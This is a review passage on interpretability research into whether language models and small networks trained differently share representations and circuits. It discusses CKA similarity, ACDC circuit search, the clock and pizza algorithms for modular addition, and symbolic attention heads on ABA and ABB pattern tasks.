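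Pairs of models that take the same kind of input agree in finer detail. Koepke and colleagues found that their overlap held up in larger datasets. Shi and colleagues found the same for pairs of Pythia models that differed only in their random seeds, as the number of images and captions grew from 256 to 16,384. By their fitted rates, however, the overlap between two different vision models would fall by more than half over that range. Changing the random seed is the mildest variation in training, so it isn't surprising that models that differ only in seed keep the most overlap.

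Bangachev and colleagues suggest why two models might agree on which things are close together but not on how close they are. They treat a representation as approximately a sum of attributes, so that "cat" combines being an animal, being furry and being a pet. Two models can recognise the same attributes but weight them differently. Things that share many attributes will be close together in both models, but how close depends on the weights. Bangachev and colleagues also found that language models and text-embedding models (which turn passages into lists of numbers for use in search) agreed more about common words than about rare ones. This would be expected if models estimate a word's attributes better the more often it appears in their training data. Two models trained on different text may therefore resemble each other closely on everyday subjects but much less on subjects that were rare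 in either model's training data.

All of this evidence concerns how models represent things in the world, not how they reason about them. Captions require no deliberation, and a shared set of attributes shows only that models represent content in similar ways.

### Why similarity and procedure can come apart

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, approach the hypothesis from the philosophy of mind. Philosophers usually distinguish a representation of a dog from a state that merely occurs when dogs are around. Jerry Fodor observed that a horse in poor light might cause the same state, so something other than the cause must determine whether the state means "dog" or "dog or badly lit horse". One common answer is that the meaning depends on the state's function, which is what the rest of the system does with it. Landau and Keren argue that similarity scores don't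 address this, because they compare patterns of activity and not how the system uses them.

Their argument carries over to reasoning. Two models could represent the numbers in a sum identically and still add them by different procedures.

The reverse can happen too. A model's last step often multiplies a representation $h$ by a matrix $W$. If some invertible matrix $V$ stretches the representation, and the last step undoes the stretching, the output stays the same:

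$$(WV^{-1})(Vh)=Wh$$

A similarity score can fall when the distances between a model's representations change, even if its answers stay the same. Shi and colleagues tested this in small linear networks that learned to compress and reconstruct their inputs. In the limit of unlimited data, where all the best solutions compute the same function, none of 500 pairs of ordinary training runs came within 0.01 of a perfect score on CKA, a measure of representational similarity. Adding weight decay, a common setting that penalises large weights, made agreement reliable when there was enough data. A low score can therefore reflect an incidental detail of training, such as whether weight decay was used.

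### A test on reasoning problems

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, tested whether models with similar representations also reason similarly. They studied 16 language models from eight families, with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters, on 800 problems. The problems were split equally among grade-school mathematics, science questions, tests of common misconceptions, and questions about the most sensible continuation of a passage. The main figures are averages over all 91 pairs of the 14 smaller models. They used the two largest models as a check.

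The researchers found that models' representations were more alike on problems that few models solved, the opposite of what we would expect if convergence came from representing reality well. The average CKA was 0.897 on the 201 problems that at most four of the 14 models solved, and 0.830 on the 224 that at least ten solved. Nearest neighbours showed the same pattern (0.645 and 0.584), as did comparisons that included the two largest models. The difference was larger among four base models, which had a CKA of 0.962 on problems that none of them solved and 0.827 on problems that all of them solved. Pairs of models were also more alike on problems where they gave different answers (0.951) than on those where they gave the same answer (0.906).

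In their second comparison, Usama and Chang split each model's layers at a "decision" point, the first layer at which a probe could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. CKA averaged 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. They concluded that models share ways of processing input but not reasoning strategies.

If models are most alike where they fail, high similarity doesn't establish that they reason in the same way. The evidence that their reasoning diverges is weaker, because low similarity scores could have several causes other than differences in reasoning.

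One limitation is that Usama and Chang recorded activity at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. This is reasonable when a model answers a multiple-choice question immediately, but when it works through a problem in writing, most of the steps come later and the readings miss them. They also tried prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning, but still took the readings before the reasoning began.

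Differences in tokenization could also plausibly explain the drop after the decision point. Late layers turn a model's internal representation into scores for the next token, and the eight families divide text into tokens differently. Two models that reached the same result by the same steps could therefore still have different representations in those layers. The name "decision point" is also misleading, because the layer at which success becomes predictable need not be the layer at which the model settles on an answer. A separate comparison by depth gives a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274.

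The gap between hard and easy problems varied by subject. CKA was higher for hard problems by 0.110 in science and 0.084 for misconceptions, but by a negligible 0.007 for continuations. In mathematics, it was lower for hard problems (0.76) than for easy ones (0.89). The four gaps average only about 0.02, so the overall gap of 0.067 may partly come from the mix of subjects in the hard and easy groups. Problems in different formats are easy to tell apart, and this alone could raise CKA in a group that contains more formats.

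Usama and Chang suggest that hard problems make attention more diffuse, and that averaging over many tokens would then make representations similar whatever a model had learned. In the six models they examined, attention was more spread out on harder problems, with correlations between 0.41 and 0.48 in magnitude. They acknowledge that this is only a correlation. If they are right, the extra similarity on hard problems comes from a lack of focused computation and is little evidence of how the models reason when they succeed.

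The researchers also tested whether a probe trained on one model's activity to predict that model's correctness would work on another model. It was 66% accurate, but always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9% of the time, so the shared signal was weak. When they removed the directions that the probes relied on, only 1.5% of answers changed. However, this test used the five problems that all 14 models had solved, which gives at most 70 answers, so 1.5% is about one answer. In a larger test, with 60 to 100 problems for each of eight models, 5.5% of answers changed.

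Usama and Chang interpret the low figures as evidence that models share this information without using it. They may be right, but a sign that a model is likely to solve a problem isn't a step in solving it. An examiner might predict from a student's expression whether the answer will be right, but the student could change expression without changing the answer. To test whether models share reasoning steps, the researchers would have had to look for an intermediate result, such as a running total, and alter it.

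Models with random weights had a higher average CKA with one another (0.864) than trained models did (0.612). Usama and Chang take this to mean that training drives models apart from a common starting point set by their architecture. The result also casts doubt on CKA as a measure of what models have learned, particularly because Usama and Chang report no calibration against shuffled inputs. Chance can't be the whole explanation, because untrained models also had the higher nearest-neighbour overlap (0.592 against 0.435), and chance would give less than 1%. The untrained models may group the problems by surface features, such as length or format, which affect even a random network's activity. If so, part of the similarity between trained models could have the same origin.

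Mathematics was an exception that deserves extra weight, because its problems most clearly require several steps of all those in the set. Models' internal representations were more alike on the mathematics problems that most of them solved. Usama and Chang propose that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so successful models have to adopt similar ones, whereas a science question can have several valid methods. They offered this explanation after seeing the result, and similar internal representations measured before the first written step can't confirm it. The explanation predicts that formal logic and manipulating symbols should show the same pattern as mathematics, but Usama and Chang did not test that prediction.

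## Whether different models solve the same task with the same circuit

A model's circuit for a task describes its procedure more closely than a similarity score does. The circuit shows what the model does with its representations and in what order, since some components use the output of earlier ones. If models trained on different data had matching circuits for a task, they would probably be following the same steps. But most studies so far have compared models trained on the same data, or one model under different conditions.

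### How researchers find and compare circuits

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) uses a task called indirect object identification. The model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Finding the circuit also requires a corrupted sentence that is almost identical but has a different answer. Here, changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes "John" the right continuation.

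The researcher treats the model as a network whose nodes are its attention heads and MLPs. An edge joins two components if the later one can read the earlier one's output. A search method called ACDC, which Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, used on models with up to 80,581 edges, then works as follows:

1. Run the model on both sentences and record what each component sends along each edge.
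2. Run the original sentence again, but replace the value on one edge with its value from the corrupted sentence.
3. If the prediction hardly changes, leave that edge corrupted. Otherwise, restore it.
4. Repeat for the other edges. Those that still carry their original values form the circuit.

In symbols, the method removes edge $e$ from the current set $C$ when

$$D\big(p_{\text{model}}\,\|\,p_{C\setminus\{e\}}\big)<\tau$$

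where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $p_{C\setminus\{e\}}$ is the prediction without that edge, and $\tau$ is a threshold that the researcher chooses. A higher threshold gives a smaller but less accurate circuit. Testing every edge in turn is slow, so other methods estimate all the effects at once from the model's gradients, which measure how its output would respond to tiny internal changes. Tigges and colleagues used one of these methods and looked for the smallest circuit with at least 80% of the full model's performance.

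To check the result, the researcher corrupts everything outside the circuit. If the model still answers "Mary", the circuit is sufficient for the task. Corrupting only the circuit should ruin performance, which would show that the model needs it. Even if a circuit passes both checks, other circuits might pass them too.

The simplest way to compare two circuits is to count their shared parts. The Jaccard index divides the number of edges in both circuits by the number in either:

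$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Two circuits of 100 edges each that share 60 edges have a Jaccard index of 60/140, or 0.43. Researchers can compute this directly for two circuits in the same model, but to compare circuits from different models, they must first decide which attention heads correspond.

Researchers can also compare circuits by function. Within one model, they can take the circuit found under one condition and measure how well it performs under another. Across models, they can check whether components that seem to do the same job affect the output in the same way.

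A third comparison uses activation patching, which copies activity from one condition into another. If the answer then matches the source condition's answer, the two conditions probably use the same internal format at that point. To patch between separately trained models, researchers first need a way to translate one model's activity into the other's.

### Networks that learn arithmetic

Early tests of the universality hypothesis used networks small enough for researchers to analyse almost completely. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks to combine elements of finite groups. A group is a set of reversible operations in which doing one and then another is always equivalent to a single operation in the set. For example, the 120 ways of rearranging five cards form a group, because one rearrangement followed by another is also a rearrangement. Each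 network received two elements, $a$ and $b$, and had to output the result of combining them, $c$.

Chughtai and colleagues concluded that all their networks used the same algorithm. It turns each element into a matrix, multiplies the two matrices, and scores every possible answer:

$$\text{score}(c)=\text{tr}\big(M(a)\,M(b)\,M(c)^{-1}\big)$$

where $M(a)$ is the matrix for $a$ and tr adds up the entries on a matrix's diagonal. For the right answer, the product inside the brackets is the identity matrix, which gives the highest possible score.

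A group usually has several families of matrices that follow its rules. For card rearrangements, one family is the numbers 1 and −1, which record whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps. Another uses four-by-four matrices. Across 50 random seeds, the networks most often learned two families, typically these two, but some learned different families or more than two, and the order in which they learned them also varied. Chughtai and colleagues took this as evidence for weak universality, in which networks share underlying principles, and against strong universality, in which they share specific features and circuits.

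Modular addition is a simple case of the same task. Numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 (mod 12). The matrices are then rotations, and the algorithm is known as the clock. It places each number $n$ on a circle at an angle of $30n$ degrees, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Their coordinates (cosine first, then sine) are

$$10\rightarrow(0.5,\,-0.87)\qquad 3\rightarrow(0,\,1)$$

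The algorithm combines these coordinates with the usual formulas for adding angles:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta=(0.5)(0)-(-0.87)(1)=0.87$$

$$\sin(\alpha+\beta)=\sin\alpha\cos\beta+\cos\alpha\sin\beta=(-0.87)(0)+(0.5)(1)=0.5$$

The point (0.87, 0.5) is at 30°, the position of 1. Each possible answer's score is the cosine of its angular distance from this point, so 1 scores 1.00, its neighbours 0 and 2 score 0.87, and 7, on the opposite side, scores −1. With 59 numbers on the circle, the neighbours would score 0.994, very close to the right answer's 1.00. Networks therefore use several circles, each with the numbers in a different order, and add the scores, because only the right answer scores the maximum on every circle.

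In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that networks trained on the same task can use a different algorithm. The "pizza" algorithm starts with the same circle but averages the two points. The midpoint between 10 and 3 is (0.25, 0.07), which lies on a line through the centre at 15°. Other pairs that sum to 1, such as 0 and 1 or 6 and 7, have midpoints on the same line, so the line identifies the answer. The algorithm is named for the regions around these lines, which are shaped like pizza slices.

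This method fails when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. The scores for a possible answer $c$ under the two algorithms are

$$\text{clock}=\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

$$\text{pizza}=\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

where $w$ is the angle between consecutive numbers. The extra factor in the pizza formula is zero for opposite numbers and only 0.26 for 10 and 3, so the network separates the possible answers less clearly. In one pizza network, a single circle gave 32.8% accuracy and three circles gave 91.4%. A clock network with three circles was always right.

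Architecture largely determined which algorithm a network learned. The clock algorithm has to multiply coordinates, which attention can do. The pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which MLPs compute easily. As Zhong and colleagues gradually increased the role of attention in one-layer transformers, the algorithm the networks learned switched sharply from pizza to clock. Wider networks needed more attention before they switched. Both kinds of network reached perfect accuracy on sums held back from training, so comparing their data or their answers would not have shown that they used different algorithms.

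Many networks used neither algorithm in its standard form. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in clean circles, and 12% or less of those with two to four layers did. Zhong and colleagues left most of the other networks for later study.

These results complicate the claim that all networks use one algorithm. In the pizza network, the clock formula still explained about 75% of the variation in output scores from a single circle, while the pizza formula explained 99%. A researcher who had tried only the clock formula might have concluded that the network used it. The two algorithms are alike at a more abstract level, since both place numbers on circles and compare angles. But they have trouble with different sums, so knowing which one a network uses helps predict its mistakes.

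Riemenschneider and Frank (2026), in *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, studied language by training small transformers to add numbers modulo 113 in two invented languages that shared no tokens. The models relied on Fourier components, the kind of sine and cosine coordinates that the clock algorithm uses. Removing the relevant components reduced accuracy by at least 96 percentage points in every model.

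Each model stored its answers for the two languages in nearly the same subspace, a small set of directions in the residual stream. The overlap was 0.944, where 1 means the subspaces coincide. The overlap between separately trained models was 0.216, barely above the 0.211 for random subspaces. Removing one language's answer subspace lowered a model's accuracy in the other language by 99 percentage points, but removing a subspace taken from another model lowered it by only 0.1 points.

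The low overlap between models isn't evidence that they use different algorithms. Two models could carry out the clock algorithm identically and still overlap no more than chance, because the directions a network uses for its circles are arbitrary and Riemenschneider and Frank did not rotate one model's activity to line up with another's.

Even within a model, the two languages used different directions for the same number. The average cosine similarity between matching answers was 0.015, where 1 would mean identical directions. Addition alone doesn't determine which direction represents which number, because doubling every number keeps correct sums correct (3 + 4 = 7 becomes 6 + 8 = 14). When the models also learned to pick the larger of two numbers, a task that doubling modulo 113 would disrupt, the similarity rose to 0.843. The tasks in the training data therefore affected how closely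 the two languages' representations matched, although their answer subspaces overlapped heavily in both cases.

### Circuits in language models

Tigges and colleagues tracked the circuits for four simple tasks, including the one about John and Mary, in Pythia language models through 300 billion tokens of training. The models had 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In the 160-million-parameter model, the circuit for the John and Mary task has three steps. First, some heads detect that a name has appeared before. Next, other heads use this information to direct attention away from the repeated name. Finally, name-mover heads copy the remaining name to the output, while copy-suppression heads make the repeated one less likely.

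The heads that did these jobs changed during training, while the procedure stayed the same. One head in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped acting as one at 30 billion, but the model's performance held up because other heads took over. Tigges and colleagues used patching to measure how much each step contributed to the final answer. The contributions stayed stable during training and were generally above 50%, with those of the name-mover and copy-suppression heads above 70%.

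Larger Pythia models had similar circuits, with small differences. The 160-million-parameter model did not use duplicate-token heads, one of the types of head that detect a repeated name, while the larger ones did. This is good evidence that models of different sizes can use the same procedure, but all Pythia models learned from the same dataset. The researchers also worked out the steps in one fully trained model and then looked for those steps in the others, so they could have missed additional steps there. They warn that harder tasks may allow a wider range of algorithms.

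The Pythia models also acquired the main components after similar amounts of training. Most developed induction heads, which continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text, soon after 2 billion tokens. However, *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports less consistent results across ten random seeds at each of five Pythia sizes. Some abilities appeared abruptly when a model learned the attention patterns the task required, and the timing depended partly on chance. The findings may differ because Tigges and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that small models learn easily.

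Changing the seed can also change the heads themselves. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* compared up to 50 copies of each of 26 small transformer designs, with each design's copies trained on the same data but from different seeds. The researchers matched each head to the one in the same layer of every other copy that directed its attention most similarly across a set of prompts. In an eight-layer design, the average match score was about 1.0 in layer 1 but only 0.70 in layer 5. Matches were worse on longer prompts and better when training included weight decay. The residual stream varied less than the heads did.

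In deeper layers, the unmatched heads tended to matter more than other heads in the same layer. They don't necessarily indicate different procedures, because one copy might do with a single head what another does with two, and a search for one-to-one matches would miss this.

The most direct comparison between model families uses a very simple task, deciding which of two numbers is larger. In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) studied models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. Qwen models of different sizes had highly consistent circuits, in which a few attention heads wrote the relevant signal. In other families, the relevant information appeared much earlier and was spread over many components. Bhardia and colleagues concluded that similar behaviour doesn't imply a shared mechanism.

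This result counts against a universal circuit, but it doesn't show that training data caused the differences, because model families also differ in architecture, training method and how they split numbers into tokens. It's also unclear how much the procedures differ, since a computation spread over many components could still go through the same intermediate results. The consistency within Qwen is weak evidence too, because those models probably share much of their training data.

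A better design would vary only the data. In *Universality of LLM mechanisms across scale and diversity*, Smith, Reddy and Schwab trained versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model that differed only in random seed, data order or the subset of data they learned from. The versions' predictions differed but became more similar as training went on. Despite the title, this result concerns the models' outputs, so it can't establish that they share circuits. Analysing these models' circuits would be a much more direct test.

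Even models' outputs do not always converge steadily during training. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that the predictions of models with different seeds first became more alike, then less alike, and then slowly more alike again, though the smaller models never recovered their earlier similarity. Agreement was also more reliable on frequent words and function words such as "the" and "of".

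### Different circuits that do the same work

All these comparisons depend on circuit searches, which can find differences that don't affect how the model does the task. Makou and colleagues tested this with a copying task. The model reads a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated words, then A B C, and should continue with D. The researchers sorted words into four bands by their frequency in the training data and added a control that mixed the bands. They ran ACDC three times for each of these five conditions, using new sequences each time, on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which produced 75 circuits.

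Edges found in only one band showed little specialisation for that band's words. When Makou and colleagues added them to the edges that appeared in all five conditions, they helped almost as much with words from other bands. Two other results had suggested that the circuits were specialised. Circuits from the same band shared slightly more edges than circuits from different bands, and in all but the smallest model, the circuits for rare words were larger.

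| Pythia model | Average share of a circuit's edges found in all five conditions | Share of the circuit's accuracy that these edges achieved alone | Benefit of one band's extra edges to other conditions, relative to its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 74% | 71% | 81% |
| 160M | 51% | 67% | 93% |
| 410M | 36% | 53% | 96% |
| 1B | 39% | 45% | 94% |
| 1.4B | 27% | 14% | 97% |

The edges common to all five conditions were therefore not enough by themselves, especially in the largest model. The set of edges found in at least three conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuit's accuracy in every model except the smallest.

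The circuits varied nearly as much when the researchers repeated a search within one band. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, only 21 to 27% of edges appeared in all three runs, yet each circuit performed equally well on the sequences from the other runs.

Redundancy in the model can explain this. Suppose either edge P or edge Q is enough to carry the same information to the output. If the search removes P first, Q becomes essential and stays in the circuit. With a slightly different set of words, removing P may look just harmful enough that the search keeps it and later removes Q. The two circuits then differ, although the model worked the same way both times. Makou and colleagues call such misleading differences "phantom specialization".

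They also swapped activity between bands. In models with at least 160 million parameters, the answer followed the copied activity at least 94% of the time, whether or not that activity came from the same band. This is weaker evidence of a shared procedure than it appears, because the swaps that worked best were late in the network, at layer 23 of 24 in one model. The model may have largely worked out the answer by then. If so, the swap shows that answers have the same internal format, but not that the model reached them by the same steps.

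The circuits weren't fully interchangeable either. In the largest model, circuits found with rare words were 92.1% accurate on common words, but circuits found with common words were only 71.7% accurate on rare ones. The full models also reached their answers later for rare words. Makou and colleagues interpret this as the same mechanism taking longer on harder input, which is plausible given how well the extra edges transferred. But they had no example of a real difference to check that their tests could detect one. They tried to create one with a reverse-copying task, but the model's accuracy was 0%.

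The study varied only word frequency, and only within individual models. Its results are a reason to distrust apparent differences between models' circuits, but they don't show that separately trained models share a mechanism.

Other changes in content may have larger effects. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) describes 32 variants of four tasks, which change features such as the number of people in a problem but keep the rule that links input to output. A circuit found on one variant worked on the other in fewer than half of the pairs tested. In some pairs, neither circuit explained the model's behaviour on the other variant. Redundant edges are less likely to explain these failures, because if the model handled both variants in the same way, a circuit sufficient for one should usually work for the other.

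However, this study used a gradient-based search that had performed poorly in tests by Makou and colleagues. In the models with at least 160 million parameters, the circuits it found recovered only 2 to 15% of the original accuracy on the copying task, while ACDC circuits of the same size recovered 79 to 99%. Some circuits may therefore have failed to transfer because they were incomplete. The circuits may also differ for reasons other than content, because adding people to a problem may add steps, while replacing common words with rare ones does not.

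### Why matching parts can also mislead

A large overlap between two models' circuits can be as misleading as a small one, because the models could have the same kinds of attention heads and combine them differently. Some heads do general jobs, such as copying an earlier word, that are useful in many procedures. Makou and colleagues cite earlier research in which the circuits for two different tasks in GPT-2 Medium shared about 78% of their attention heads.

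Researchers often test whole components rather than individual edges, which makes this harder to notice. When they keep a head in the circuit, they keep all its outgoing connections, including those the search rejected. Makou and colleagues tried both methods on the edges common to all five conditions. Accuracy was between 0.12 and 0.62 with only those edges, but between 0.51 and 0.99 with every connection from the components involved. A list of matching heads can therefore look like a complete explanation even when it omits connections that the procedure requires.

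Heads of the same type can have opposite effects on performance. In the original analysis of the John and Mary task, which used GPT-2 Small, copy-suppression heads made performance worse by lowering the score of the correct name. Tigges and colleagues found that in Pythia, these heads improve performance by lowering the score of the wrong name. In both models, the heads lower the score of a word that is already a strong candidate, and the rest of the circuit determines which word that is.

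The same cautions apply to attention heads that seem to handle abstract rules and to a proposed circuit for syllogisms, both of which involve more reasoning than copying a word.

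## How training data decides whether a model learns abstract rules

A reader who sees "dog cat dog" and then "sun tree" can guess that the next word is "sun" by following the pattern, in which the third word repeats the first. Researchers write this pattern as ABA. In an ABB pattern, such as "dog cat cat", the third word repeats the second, so the word after "sun tree" would be "tree". Psychologists have used patterns like these to test whether seven-month-old infants learn rules, and interpretability researchers now use them to test language models. Because the words are arbitrary, a model can't succeed by having often seen them together in its training data.

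### Three kinds of attention head

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied this task in Llama 3.1 70B. They gave the model two completed examples and an unfinished one, using random tokens instead of familiar words, and it continued the pattern correctly 95% of the time. They proposed that it works in three steps, with a different kind of attention head for each:

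1. In the early layers, symbol abstraction heads compare the words within each completed example. At the second "dog", they detect a match with the first word, and they pass on the role A instead of the word "dog".
2. In the middle layers, symbolic induction heads work at the end of the text, where the next word is due. They look back at the last word of each completed example, find role A there, and predict that role A comes next.
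3. In the later layers, retrieval heads find the word with role A in the unfinished example and copy "sun" to the output.

Role A works as a pointer. It indicates where to find the word "sun" rather than containing the word itself, so the same steps can handle any words. Yang and colleagues call these mechanisms symbolic because algebra and logic also rely on variables that can stand for anything.

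To find out whether a head carries a role or a word, they needed pairs of prompts that differ in one but not the other. In terms of the example, such a pair would be:

- dog cat dog, sun tree ... (ABA, so the answer is "sun")
- cat dog dog, tree sun ... (ABB, so the answer is again "sun")

Both completed examples end in "dog", and both prompts have the same answer. If a head at the final "dog" carries only the word, copying its activity from the ABB prompt into the ABA prompt should make no difference. If it carries the role, the model should now treat the example as ABB and answer "tree". Yang and colleagues scored the effect as

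$$s=(\text{tree}^*-\text{sun}^*)-(\text{tree}-\text{sun})$$

where each word stands for the score that the model gives it as the next word, and an asterisk marks the scores after copying. If "sun" leads by 5 points before the copying and by 3 points after it, $s=-3-(-5)=2$.

Copying activity at the last word of the completed examples had an effect in the early layers, and copying it at the end of the prompt had an effect in the middle layers. For the retrieval heads, the researchers kept the rule and swapped only the words of the unfinished example, which had an effect in later layers still. They also switched heads off, starting with the highest-scoring ones. The probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero for each of the three kinds of head. In the control tests, it fell that far only after they had switched off almost all of the model's heads.

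The roles aren't completely separate from the words, since the output of the abstraction and symbolic induction heads still carried some information about which words were in the prompt. But a probe trained to tell ABA from ABB on one set of words was more than 98% accurate on a completely different set, so part of the activity represents the rule the same way regardless of the words.

Yang and colleagues found little overlap between symbolic induction heads and ordinary induction heads, even though *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) had reported that some ordinary induction heads match abstract patterns as well as literal sequences. When they scored every head as both types, the correlation was only 0.11. The symbolic induction heads overlapped far more (0.86) with the heads that produce function vectors, which are task summaries that researchers can extract from one prompt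 and add to another.

### The same heads in other models

Yang and colleagues tested 12 more models, with ten completed examples in each prompt. The Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models did the task almost perfectly, and all had the three kinds of head in the same order. The four GPT-2 models did poorly and had no clear abstraction heads. Three developers trained the successful families separately, so the match is fairly good evidence of a shared procedure, even if some of their training text overlaps.

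The content of the steps is more informative than their order, because a model has to work out a role before using it, and use it before producing the right word. But a model doesn't have to represent roles separately from words, and one that relied on familiar combinations of words instead would have failed the copying test.

The researchers also found the three steps in two harder tasks: analogies between strings of letters and verbal analogies based on synonyms and antonyms. Heads that mattered for the ABA and ABB patterns also tended to matter for the letter strings. For the verbal analogies, the correlations in head importance were low or negative, even between synonyms and antonyms. The model therefore seems to follow a similar procedure for different content but use partly different heads.

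Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, independently repeated the search in Gemma 2-2B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B. All three models had the three kinds of head even when the prompt contained a single completed example. Gemma got only 17% of ABA prompts right with one example, but 99% with ten. Largely the same heads were at work in both cases, but individual heads had up to eight times the effect with ten examples. The examples seem to strengthen a procedure that the model had already learned in training.

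In another test, Wessel gave Gemma only the equivalent of "sun tree", with no completed examples, and copied in the activity of 16 heads from runs with ten examples. Activity from an ABA run raised the share of "sun" answers from 1% to 56%, and activity from an ABB run raised the share of "tree" answers from 8% to 73%. When Wessel copied only the retrieval heads from the ABA run, the model answered "sun" just 18% of the time. This suggests that the larger effect didn't come only from those heads carrying the answer across, which was possible because both runs had ended with the same two words.

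The three models differed in how much the rule depended on the words. Wessel copied only the activity of the symbolic induction heads from a ten-example prompt into a one-example prompt that shared no words with it. In Llama, accuracy on ABA prompts rose to 83%, the same as when the prompts shared words. Copying between prompts with different words was about two-thirds as effective as copying between prompts with shared words in Gemma, and about half as effective in Qwen. So models can go through the same steps but differ in how abstractly they carry them out. Because these models differ in size, design and data, the comparison can't show which of these is responsible.

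### The flip rate

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) isolated the effect of data by training their own networks. (Webb had also worked on the Llama study.) The networks had the same design as GPT-2 Small and were trained only to read five words, such as "dog cat dog sun tree", and produce the sixth. Li and Webb made the training data more or less varied and checked whether the network had learned an abstract rule.

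Their check begins with 1,000 ABA prompts and 1,000 ABB prompts built from the same words. At the third word, which has role A in one set and role B in the other, they averaged the network's activity over each set. The same words appear in both averages, so the difference between the averages reflects the role alone. They then took a new prompt and changed the activity at its third word, in every layer at once:

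$$z\leftarrow z-\hat e_A+\hat e_B$$

Here $z$ is the activity, $\hat e_A$ is the average for role A and $\hat e_B$ is the average for role B. The words in the prompt stay the same. If the network represents role A the same way for every word, and uses that representation, it should now continue "dog cat dog sun tree" with "tree". The flip rate is the percentage of prompts on which the network switches to the other rule's answer.

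A network that learned to recognise repetition separately for each word should have a low flip rate, because a single average would match few of its many separate signals. A high flip rate is therefore good evidence of an abstract role. A low flip rate is harder to interpret without other tests, because a network that keeps an abstract rule somewhere other than the third word should also have one.

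### More varied data, more abstract rules

Li and Webb varied four properties of the training data. For these comparisons they measured the flip rate when a network first reached 95% accuracy.

| Property | Flip rate with less varied data | Flip rate with more varied data | Performance on new prompts with less varied data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of different training prompts | Near 0% with 200 | 100% from 100,000 | Poor |
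| Size of the vocabulary | 0% with 50 words, 5% with 100 | Close to 100% from 500 words | Good |
| Number of rules, with 100 words | 5% with two | 95% with ten | Good |
| Share of words tied to one role | Near 0% when all are tied | 98% when none are | Good, if words keep their roles |

The result for 200 prompts is the least surprising, because those networks hadn't learned the rule in any form. They had memorised their training prompts and failed on new ones. The networks with a 100-word vocabulary completed new prompts correctly, but their flip rate was still only 5%.

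The effect of adding rules is less clear than it appears from the figures, because the researchers also made the patterns longer. The two rules were the three-word patterns ABA and ABB, while the ten rules were all five-word patterns, such as ABCBA and AABAB. Either change could have pushed the networks towards an abstract solution.

They found a similar but weaker effect when the network had to remember which description belongs to whom. For example, the correct answer after "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" is "tall". Large language models are thought to solve such problems by giving a name and its description the same label, and the intervention swapped these labels. The flip rate fell from 100% to 44% as more words became tied to one role. It was 23% with a vocabulary of five words and close to 100% with every larger vocabulary.

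Another study, *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026), used sequences generated from between 8 and 1,024 different tables of transition probabilities. Depending on the number of tables and the length of training, the transformer's predictions closely matched one of four ideal predictors, two that had memorised the tables and two that could handle new ones. Its attention patterns changed along with its predictions. The same design can therefore learn any of several procedures, partly depending on how varied its training data is.

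### One behaviour, two mechanisms

In Li and Webb's remaining experiment, some words appeared in only one role during training. For example, if "dog" and "sun" only ever have role A, and "cat" and "tree" only ever have role B, a network that reads "dog cat dog sun tree" can answer without comparing any words. It can learn that "dog" is an A word, and that when the third word is an A word, the answer is the first word of the new pair. This shortcut and the real rule both give the right answer on every prompt that respects the roles. When every word was tied to one role, accuracy on such prompts stayed near its maximum, while the flip rate fell to nearly zero.

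Two networks can therefore give the same answers in different ways, one by comparing words and the other by recognising them. To tell the two apart by their behaviour, Li and Webb reversed the words' roles at test. In "cat dog cat tree sun", the pattern is still ABA and the right answer is "tree". A network that uses the shortcut recognises "cat" as a B word and picks the second word of the new pair, "sun". With a vocabulary of 100 words, networks trained with every word tied to a role failed on the reversed prompts, while networks trained with no such ties did the task well.

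This failure is stronger evidence of a second mechanism than the flip rate is. Li and Webb measured the flip rate in this experiment on the reversed prompts, which the networks with fully tied words were already getting wrong, so it doesn't directly measure how those networks produced their correct answers. The 98% flip rate with no tied words also needs explaining, because the paper's training curves for this experiment come from networks with 100-word vocabularies, and such networks had a flip rate of only 5% in the vocabulary experiment. The networks in this experiment may have trained for longer, since the flip rate at that vocabulary size rose late in training.

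Networks with larger vocabularies did well on reversed prompts even when every word had been tied to one role. So tying words to roles doesn't by itself prevent a network from learning something more general. One plausible reason is that memorising the roles of 10,000 words takes more training than learning to compare three words. But the reversed test can't rule out every shortcut. A network could learn to choose whichever word in the new pair had the same role in training as the third word. In "cat dog cat tree sun", "cat" and "tree" were both B words in training, so a network using this shortcut would also answer "tree", without checking whether any word had been repeated.

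### Rules that appear late in training

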